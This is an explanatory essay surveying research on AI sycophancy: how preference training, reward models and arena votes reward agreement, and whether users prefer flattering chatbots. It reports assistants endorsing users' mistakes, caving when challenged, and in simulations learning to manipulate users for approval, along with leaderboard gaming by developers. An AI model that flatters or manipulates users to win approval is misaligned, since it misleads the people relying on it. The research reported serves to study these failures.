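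Raters can be biased towards agreement without favouring either side of a debate. They might prefer an answer that praises higher taxes when the user supports them, and one that criticises them when the user doesn't. A reward model could then learn to reward agreement even if the data covered both sides equally. Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions.

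Because the gap is an average of logarithms, endorsement can win most comparisons and still have the lower mean reward. Suppose nine endorsements in ten beat corrections 60:40, but the tenth encourages something dangerous and loses 99 times in 100. Endorsement still wins 54% of mixed pairs. The average of the logarithms, however, is

0.9 × ln(60/40) + 0.1 × ln(1/99) = 0.36 − 0.46 = −0.09

Very weak optimisation would therefore reduce agreement.

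This protection disappears quickly as optimisation strengthens, because training can remove the dangerous endorsements and keep the mild ones. In this example, agreement starts to rise once β passes about 0.1. A model that began at 20% would reach 63% at β = 5, almost as high as if the raters had never objected to anything. Raters' objections to extreme flattery therefore do little to discourage subtle flattery.

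Raters' choices may also fail to fit the formula. They might prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, which no set of scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues construct a case of this kind in which the average log-odds favour agreement but the fitted rewards favour correction. They also prove a limit on how far this can go. If *B* is the average log-odds and ε is the fitted model's average error in predicting mixed pairs, then

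mean reward gap ≥ *B* − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where all the true and predicted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ. For instance, if they all lie between 20% and 80%, an average bias equivalent to 60:40 guarantees a gap in favour of agreement as long as the average error is below about 6.5 percentage points.

### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested this by adding a user's mistaken opinion to questions from collections such as TriviaQA. One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. Others challenge an answer the assistant has already given. For each prompt, language models wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. The researchers then scored the answers with three public reward models based on human preferences.

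The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

Corrections therefore scored higher on most prompts, and the theory predicts that light training will make the assistant more honest on those prompts. The overall effect depends on the size of the gaps and how often the base model endorses each belief, but the 30% to 40% figure reflects only the direction of each gap.

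To test whether the gap predicts behaviour, Shapira and colleagues used a simpler kind of optimisation called best-of-N. The assistant writes N answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest, so raising N is like raising β. The effect on agreement again depends on a covariance, but an answer's weight now depends on how its score ranks among the base model's answers, not on the size of its lead. If every endorsement scored even slightly higher than every correction, a model that endorsed a belief 20% of the time would return an endorsement 59% of the time with N = 4 and 97% of the time with N = 16.

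The researchers separated the prompts where agreement had scored higher from those where correction had. As N grew, the selected answers endorsed the user's mistake more often in the first group and less often in the second. The researchers had sorted the prompts using answers from other language models, so the score gaps evidently carry over from one model's answers to another's. But they used the same reward model to sort the prompts and pick the answers, so the result is less surprising than it might seem. They also started with finished reward models and didn't measure the bias of the raters behind them, so they can't confirm that this bias caused the gaps.

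Shapira and colleagues also compared an assistant with a version that had been through RLHF, and the RLHF version agreed with users' mistakes more often. This fits the theory, but they compared only one pair of ready-made models, which could differ for reasons other than RLHF.

The instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the agreeing answers may have sounded more encouraging or less hesitant, and that they didn't control for length or tone. Some of the reward gap could reflect a preference for warm or confident writing. They add that companies often use larger, private reward models, and that real training has limited data and imperfect optimisation, which could change the predicted effect. Also, not every prompt contained a mistake. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

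Newer reward models are probably less sycophantic. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five by adding a user's suggested answer to questions that the reward model could otherwise judge correctly. All five showed some sycophancy, but the four newer ones showed much less than the older one, which was built on a small language model called DeBERTa. One of Shapira and colleagues' three reward models was also built on DeBERTa. The two experiments measure different things, so these results can't be used to update the 30% to 40% figure.

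Whether optimisation increases or reduces sycophancy can also depend on the method. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, studied whether assistants praised poems more when users said they liked them. Reinforcement learning with the Starling reward model seemed to increase this tendency slightly, but best-of-N selection with the same reward model clearly reduced it. They applied best-of-N to a different assistant, so the method may not be the only reason for the difference.

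### Sycophancy without biased raters

Even if a model becomes more sycophantic during preference training, its raters may not have wanted agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B, an open model, before and after its developers applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The researchers asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, then objected with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

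The training pairs didn't seem to favour agreement. An AI judge labelled about 6% of the chosen answers, and about 6% of the rejected ones, as agreeing with the user's stated view. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen just 10.6% of the time.

Most of the increase came from pairs that the developers had created without judging the answers individually. A large model wrote every "chosen" answer and a much smaller one wrote every "rejected" answer, on the assumption that the large model's would usually be better. The large model was 22.5 times more likely to give way when a user objected. Training with DPO made the assistant more like the large model and less like the small one, including in how often it gave way, even though the pairs contained almost no examples of giving way. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the assistant gave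 way 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones.

This is compatible with the first part of Shapira and colleagues' theory, since DPO implicitly maximises a reward that can be correlated with agreement. But here the correlation came from who wrote the answers, and no human rater had expressed a preference for sycophancy. The result may not apply to larger models or other kinds of sycophancy, because Blank and colleagues trained only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested only one kind.

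AI judges can introduce a bias of their own. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make them more sycophantic while changing as little else as possible. People picked the sycophantic version about 50% of the time, and four reward models picked it about as often. Three general-purpose AI models acting as judges picked it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaced human raters with such judges could amplify a taste that the raters didn't have.

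### How training differs from a market

Users see a model in preference training as a single advisor that adapts, but inside the model, training works like selection among possible answers. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) starts from an equation in evolutionary biology that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. One part is the covariance between a trait and relative fitness, which is how fast each type grows compared with the average. The other comes from changes in the individuals themselves. Shapira and colleagues' rule has the same form as the first part, with answers as the population and e^(β × reward) / *Z* as their relative fitness. The same covariance describes how the candid share of advisors falls from 50% to 29% when clients drop three of five candid advisors.

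Markets and training can only select among differences that already exist. If there are no yes-men, clients can't favour them until one arrives or an existing advisor becomes one. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also appears in the equation for the spread of trading strategies in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), where *p* is one strategy's share of the market.

Time in a market has much the same effect as β. In *Evolutionary Model of a Anonymous Consumer Durable Market* (2013), when a product has a constant advantage over its rival, the logarithm of the ratio between their market shares rises at a steady rate. The log-odds of endorsement rise just as steadily with β. In the earlier model of an accurate advisor competing with a yes-man, where clients saw 30% of outcomes, the ratio of the yes-man's share to the accurate advisor's grew by a factor of 1.24 each round.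 At that rate, matching the effect of training on the 60:40 preference at β = 10 would take about 19 rounds.

During those 19 rounds, real clients would have to try the advisors, and some would find out that the yes-man had been wrong. But a reward model is a fixed record of what raters liked, and a developer can optimise against it very strongly in a single training run without anyone learning how the advice turned out. Developers can choose to optimise less strongly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers built models to predict when users would give a thumbs-up. They did not use these predictions directly as a reward, partly because users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They used them only as extra scores when ranking sampled answers, which is a weaker form of optimisation.

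A market can also serve people with different tastes, because those who want to be corrected can keep an advisor who corrects them, but preference training usually combines everyone's choices into one reward model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe this as building a "mythical" user to represent people who disagree. Suppose 70% of raters choose endorsement over correction 80% of the time, and the other 30% choose correction 80% of the time. Together they choose endorsement 62% of the time. If the base model endorses the belief 20% of the time, training at β = 10 raises that to 97% for everyone, including the people who wanted to be corrected. Gölz and colleagues prove that in the worst cases, RLHF can leave users much less satisfied on average than they would be with the best model allowed under the same limit on straying from the base model.

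A single model can reach a very large number of people. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). But a model may not treat all its users alike. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that, in simulations, models trained on users' reactions could learn to manipulate users to win their approval. Switching to another company's assistant helps only if its training rewarded something different.

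## What do human raters and arena voters reward?

Preference training can amplify raters' preference for either agreement or correction, so it matters which they prefer when a user is wrong. The usual explanation of sycophancy is that raters reward it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided much of the early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, then looked for its source in human judgements.

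Researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which paid workers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices when the other features were equal. Their model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices held out from training, about as many as a much larger reward model trained on the same data.

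An answer's agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors that a worker would choose it. But workers also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. These results don't show which answer a worker would choose when the user is mistaken.

Sharma and colleagues tested this more directly with 266 misconceptions. For each one, an AI model wrote an answer that agreed with the misconception and another that corrected it and explained why. To make each agreeing answer as persuasive as they could, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Crowd-workers, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

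These workers were judging someone else's misconception, so they had no pride to protect. When they picked the wrong answer, a persuasive argument had probably fooled them. The experiment therefore measures how well outsiders can spot a falsehood and provides little evidence about how people react to being corrected.

The reward model used for Claude 2, an assistant Anthropic released in 2023, showed a similar pattern. It scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, but usually scored an explained correction above the agreeing answer. On the hardest misconceptions, the agreeing answer still beat the explained correction 45% of the time. Optimising against this reward model made some kinds of sycophancy more common and others less common. The assistant was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues concluded only that human preferences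 were likely part of the cause of sycophancy.

The behaviors that researchers call sycophancy may not all have the same cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses separate tests for changing an answer when the user objects, repeating the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image. A rater who enjoys hearing their own opinions repeated may not want an assistant to abandon a correct answer.

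### Agreement with users who are right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and choices from Community Alignment, in which people in five countries pick one of four answers. They kept the conversations in which the user had made a claim, and an AI grader judged whether each claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table compares the preferred answer with the one it beat.

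| | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (more minus less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The first two figures are close to the 60:40 preference in the worked example of preference training, but that example concerned false beliefs, and many of the users in these datasets were right. The next table gives the same gap, in percentage points, for some combinations of validity and subject.

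| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The HH-RLHF workers mostly favoured agreement when the user's claim was valid, and much less so when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. Arena voters showed the opposite pattern. In one of the researchers' examples of such an invalid claim, a tenant plans to ruin a negligent landlord's ratings by posting reviews from several accounts. A sycophantic reply sympathises with the tenant and goes along with the plan, while a good one sympathises but points out that the reviews would be fake.

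The grader also marked whether each answer agreed inappropriately. In every dataset, both answers received the same mark in at least 80% of pairs. When only one answer agreed inappropriately, it won 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment. These figures come closest to measuring whether raters choose sycophancy over a better answer, and they suggest a slight preference for it in two datasets and none in the third.

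When only one of two arena answers wrongly challenged the user, that answer lost about 74% of the time. Voters therefore punished unwarranted challenges much more than they rewarded unwarranted agreement.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of agreement. The two answers in an arena vote usually come from different models, and the more agreeable one may also have been clearer or more complete. The grading is also imprecise. On 299 test answers, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time, and all its errors were acceptable answers marked as sycophantic. But when two other AI models regraded the Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF answers, their marks matched the first grader's only 71% and 78% of the time. The overall gap stayed positive in every dataset with every grader. The researchers report that check only for the overall gaps, so the figure of +23.4 points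 depends on a single grader.

### Whose question is it?

The three datasets put raters in different positions. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, while HH-RLHF workers only pretend to have asked. Community Alignment was designed to study differences in people's values, which may encourage raters to think about what a good answer should be. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these arrangements affect what people reward, as well as the answers.

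Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people are most biased when they rate answers to their own questions. The results for invalid moral claims fit this conjecture, but the overall gaps don't, since they were slightly larger among the HH-RLHF workers than among arena voters. Users also talked about themselves more often in the Community Alignment conversations (37%) than in the arena ones (about 10%), so we can't attribute the whole difference to the instructions. A fair test of the conjecture would have the person who asked and a stranger rate the same pair of answers.

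Community Alignment raters didn't always penalize agreement with mistakes, either. Raters in the United States preferred more agreeable answers to invalid factual claims by 10.1 points, though this result rests on only 375 comparisons. They preferred less agreeable answers by 14.2 points when people made contested claims about themselves.

Raters' preference for agreement was also stronger when the user sounded defensive or had already made up their mind. When arena users had made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, the preferred answer was slightly less agreeable than the other, by 3.5 points. Arena users vote on the answers to their own questions, so this suggests that some clients reward correction. An advisor who corrects people might do well with those clients and badly with the rest, and an average over all votes would hide the difference.

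Higher stakes didn't reliably make raters more careful. Between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations, the gap in favour of agreement fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF but rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in the arena. The arena gap may have grown because voters cared more about being right when the matter was serious to them, but the data don't include their motives.

### When the rater is a machine

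When Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to add flattery, AI judges chose the flattering versions far more often than people did. Reward models chose them about as often as people did, but disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the pairs of answers.

The questions in that experiment expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The rewritten answers exaggerated their agreement and sometimes praised the question. People split evenly, so on average they had little preference for or against this kind of flattery. The result doesn't show how they would choose between a false statement and a correction, and again the raters were judging answers to questions someone else had asked.

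The written instructions for an AI judge can also introduce a bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and had an AI model write grading instructions for each without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "supportiveness" penalised answers that challenged the user's position. A small model trained on these instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite of each value. However, the values behind this 2.95-point difference were chosen because they seemed likely to produce one, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

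Sycophancy can also increase after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. Raters are not involved at that stage, although earlier training on their choices may have taught the models to respond to profiles this way.

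### What style adds to a vote

Human raters have clearer preferences about how an answer looks. In training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people chose an answer with a list or similar structure over one without it 65.5% of the time. A model could therefore rise in an arena's ranking by formatting its answers better, without becoming more accurate or more agreeable.

Arenas try to correct for this with style control, which LMArena's researchers introduced in 2024. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula for each feature of style. With one feature, such as bold text, the formula becomes

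P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a* − *γd*))

Here *a* and *b* are the models' scores, *d* is how much more bold text A's answer contains than B's, and *γ* measures how strongly bold text is associated with winning. The statistician estimates *γ* and the scores together from the votes. A model that wins partly by using more bold text than its rivals then gets a lower score than it would without *γ*.

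Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B, so its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. A's answers typically use two standard deviations more bold text than B's, and each standard deviation raises the odds by 11%. Dividing 1.5 by 1.11² gives adjusted odds of 1.22 to 1. The adjusted ranking would predict that A wins 55% of votes when both models use the same amount of bold text.

The 11% figure comes from *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The study left out ties and measured only the text that voters had seen when they voted. According to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), the arena's visitors are members of the public who ask their own questions without pay or an account, and many use it in schools and universities.

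Bold text and varied vocabulary were the features most reliably associated with winning. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text raised the odds of winning by 11.0%, which would turn an even contest into a 53% chance. The same increase in vocabulary variety raised the odds by 16.8%, for a 54% chance. Longer answers also did better, but length, lists and headings tend to appear together, so their separate effects can't be estimated precisely.

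Bold text was associated with a 15.8% increase in the odds of winning when people voted after one question, but only 3.1% when they voted after more than one. The figure for vocabulary hardly changed. People may rely less on layout as they read more of a conversation, but those who choose to continue may also have different questions or habits from those who stop.

These small advantages can change a ranking considerably when many models have similar scores. After Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, length and language, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, and gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48.

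The adjusted rankings weren't better measures of ability than the raw ranking. The researchers compared the arena's rankings of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of what models can do. The correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting also gave a slightly lower correlation on each of six narrower tests. The differences between the raw and formatting-adjusted rankings could all be due to chance, but there is no sign that adjusting for formatting helped.

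If bold text sways voters regardless of content, style control removes a bias. But if better models organise their answers more clearly, it removes part of what makes them better. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change the formatting without changing the content. Until then, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

Zilinskas and colleagues counted formatting marks, words and sentence lengths, but didn't record whether an answer contradicted the voter, so style effects don't show how voters respond to disagreement. An assistant can use the same formatting and vocabulary whether it corrects someone or flatters them. If arena voters favour agreement, style control will leave most of that preference in the models' scores, because the formula has no term for agreement.

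### Choosing the model that voters like

Developers can use an arena's votes before they release a model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million votes on Chatbot Arena. They found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

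Some of the benefit is luck, because every score is an estimate from a limited number of votes. Arenas usually report scores on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, and one scored 1,069 while the other scored 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. A company that published only the higher score would have gained 17 points without changing the model. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

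Simulations also showed that testing more versions raises the best score. But the paper's estimates of the gain conflict. One passage gives about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing twenty.

A preference for agreement would be hard to see against this much noise. In the earlier example, arena voters are mistaken on one question in ten. If a flatterer won 55% of the votes on those questions, as inappropriate agreement did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' arena data, and half of the rest, it would win only 50.5% of all votes. That lead is worth less than 4 points on the arena's scale, or about a fifth of the gap between the two identical copies. A developer who picks the highest-scoring version will seldom pick the more agreeable one just because it is more agreeable, unless the versions differ in agreeableness on many more questions.

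When versions differ in ways that voters notice, private testing selects for what voters like, because they only say which answer they prefer and the developer drops the versions that lose. Private testing also gives developers more questions and votes to learn from, so they can adapt their models to the arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the arena's data. In their experiment, a model's win rate on a test built from arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when they raised the share of arena data in its training from zero to 70%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited.

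Singh and colleagues warn that the version of a model that wins arena votes may not be the one people can use. They point to Llama 4 Maverick, where Meta entered one version in the arena and released another. Users can learn little from such a version's high rank about the model they will get. The case shows that Meta thought it worthwhile to prepare a special version for voters, but not that this version was more sycophantic.

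Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the arena, and LMArena has disputed the criticisms. The experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on who is right about the arena's policies, since any ranking based on a limited number of votes will reward repeated attempts.

### Insincere votes and rising standards

Even a vote may not reflect what the voter likes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used more than 100,000 recorded arena votes to simulate attempts to promote a particular model. Voting dishonestly, choosing questions carefully or adding other models could each raise the model by as many as 15 to 20 places, and combining them could raise it by up to 45. Because these were simulations, they don't show how often anyone has manipulated a ranking.

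Honest voters' standards can also change. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that stayed the same. The share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that were often compared in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among the same voters, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, so newcomers with higher standards can't explain all of the change.

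Voters' choices between the models were much steadier. When they picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the beginning. Rising standards therefore affect rankings based on those choices less than they affect a simple approval rating, which could fall even if the model hadn't changed. A developer who compared approval of an older, blunter assistant with approval of a newer, more agreeable one could think voters' tastes had changed when their standards had risen.

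The records Chen and colleagues used contain no questions or answers, so we cannot tell whether voters also became less tolerant of flattery. A voter who had become harder to please might have rejected both a flattering answer and a curt correction.

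## Do users prefer and return to the assistant that agrees with them?

An arena visitor can vote for a flattering answer and never use that model again. A company that sells an assistant cares more about whether people come back, and the results of two large studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether sycophancy helps with that. In one, people said they were more likely to return to a chatbot that took their side. In the other, people were slightly less keen to keep a chatbot that the researchers had made more sycophantic.

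### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found a preference for agreement in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be wrong. In one dispute, a man told his family at Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either defended the poster or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either defended or condemned their actions.

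Participants then answered questions on scales that ran up to 7. The table shows how many points higher or lower the average answer was when the reply took the person's side.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the advisor's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the advisor's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
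| Likely to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

These differences are all unlikely to be due to chance. In the experiment with real conflicts, people rated the agreeing chatbot about 9% higher for quality, 8% to 9% higher for trust and 13% higher for how likely they were to use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, about 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

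The researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper with the same title). They had also looked for ambiguous conflicts, in which either side might have a good case, so the chatbot must sometimes have condemned people who had done little wrong. Some of its lower ratings may therefore reflect a fair response to bad advice rather than a dislike of honest criticism.

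The imagined disputes test correct disagreement better, because the forum had already judged the poster to be at fault. People still preferred the agreeing reply there, by a somewhat wider margin. But they were defending somebody else's behaviour and had read only that person's account of it.

Many people would still have gone back to the condemning chatbot after spending eight turns with it and being told they were wrong. The gain of 0.61 points was a 13% increase, which implies that the condemning chatbot's average score for being used again was about 4.7 out of 7, above the midpoint.

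Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, the experiments can't show whether agreement attracted people or condemnation put them off.

### Making an ordinary assistant more agreeable

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary assistant with a more sycophantic one. Each of 1,510 Americans made ten decisions from a list of 30, such as how much to invest in a fund, how much of $3 to give to a stranger, and how much tax an imaginary person owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting for about three minutes with one of the two assistants.

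Both versions of the assistant mostly raised arguments that supported the participant's leaning. These made up about 62% of the ordinary version's arguments and 77% of the arguments from the version that the researchers had told to help people feel confident in their leaning. The second version also agreed with participants and flattered them more than the ordinary one did in all 30 tasks.

After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was from 1 to 5. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. They knew that the researchers would act on one such choice for 1% of participants. Conlon and Schwardmann also varied the underlying model at random.

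| | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Share wanting the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.3 percentage points |

On average, 65% of people wanted the same chatbot again, and sycophancy made little difference. The share was 1.5 percentage points lower for sycophantic chatbots, which could be chance (0.05 < p < 0.10), but the estimate is precise enough to make any real increase in demand unlikely. People clearly preferred the newer model, so they evidently could tell chatbots apart and cared which one they got.

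The ordinary assistant also helped people decide. Among participants who decided alone, those leaning in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart. Talking to the ordinary assistant narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, as each group moved towards the other. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the assistant would push the groups further apart.

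With the more sycophantic version, the gap was almost the same as without any AI. Conlon and Schwardmann think that the ordinary assistant, although it favoured people's side, still gave them enough information and counterarguments to change their minds. The more sycophantic version apparently didn't, which may be why people found it less useful.

### Four versions in one experiment

Both results could be correct, because Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fair amount of agreement with even more. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, covered both comparisons in one experiment. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" one that put accuracy before agreement, an ordinary one with no special instructions, and two that were mildly and strongly sycophantic. 200 people discussed three policy questions,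 such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, each with one version.

The objective version, which agreed with people less than the ordinary one did, scored lower than all three others for respect and satisfaction, and lower than the ordinary one for trust. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. The two sycophantic versions agreed more than the ordinary one, but neither scored reliably better than it on any of these measures.

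The objective version was also much harder to talk out of a correct answer. In a separate test, after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, the mildly sycophantic one 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. All four did about equally well on questions without such pressure. Users therefore preferred the ordinary version to a more reliable one, although they had no chance to see this difference in the policy discussions.

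With only about 50 people per version, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a small rise in scores from extra sycophancy. The ordinary version's scores were also near the top of the scale, which left little room for higher ones. The instructions changed tone as well as agreement. The objective version was told to stay respectful, but people still rated its respectfulness about 0.8 points lower, so they may have disliked its manner more than its opinions.

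In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with each of three unlabelled chatbots, then choose one to continue with. The chatbots had the same instructions on tone, but one affirmed the person's views, one challenged them and one stayed neutral. The affirming chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

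This result is weaker evidence that people prefer sycophancy than it looks, because the neutral chatbot was less agreeable than an ordinary assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues made it by having the model remove any validating language from each reply in a second pass. So people rejected an assistant with unusually little validation, as they did in Naveed and Fain's experiment, and had no ordinary assistant to choose instead. Even so, 45% preferred one of the two chatbots that didn't take their side.

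*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Here too, people enjoyed disagreeable chatbots less and were less inclined to use them again, according to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that people were about as likely to call the chatbot objective when it had taken their side as when it had condemned them. After one conversation, these people showed little sign of discounting the chatbot's agreement, as the theory of advice assumes clients eventually do with a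 yes-man.

### Quarrels, tax forms and real choices

The type of question may matter as well as the comparison. Someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly has a reason to want a particular answer. Most people have no such stake in an imaginary person's tax bill, so they have no reason to prefer a wrong answer that flatters them. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants wanted to feel understood, which matters little when the question is about tax.

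Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks included moral choices, such as giving money to a stranger, and the ordinary assistant reduced the gap between the two groups about as much in these tasks as in the others. But that result concerns people's decisions, not which assistant they liked. The sums were also small, and no one had to defend something they had already done. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may do more harm where a person's identity or ego is involved.

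Naveed and Fain's results suggest the topic can't be the whole explanation. Their policy questions were closer to politics than to tax forms, and extra sycophancy still didn't make users prefer the assistant more. Nobody seems to have given the same set of assistants, including an ordinary one, to some people with a personal conflict and others with a practical problem.

Many everyday conversations are practical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with its assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for signs that Claude might distort users' view of reality or weaken their control over their own judgement and actions. The risk was minimal in technical subjects such as software development, which alone made up about 40% of use. The study's estimates imply that about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the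 user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

So a company that looked only at average satisfaction could easily overlook what happens in the riskiest conversations. Only one in 1,300 conversations is in this group, but at 100 million conversations a day, that is about 76,000 daily.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly lower and also chose it slightly less often, so their data don't support the idea that people praise a flatterer in a survey but choose differently when the choice counts. The incentive was weak, though, since a choice had at most a 1% chance of affecting one short conversation. The other experiments didn't use incentives, so they can't show whether the people who said they preferred agreement would have paid for it.

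### How much agreement is enough?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that today's assistants may already validate users about as much as users like. On this view, a little more agreement would make a cold assistant more appealing to users and a gushing one less appealing.

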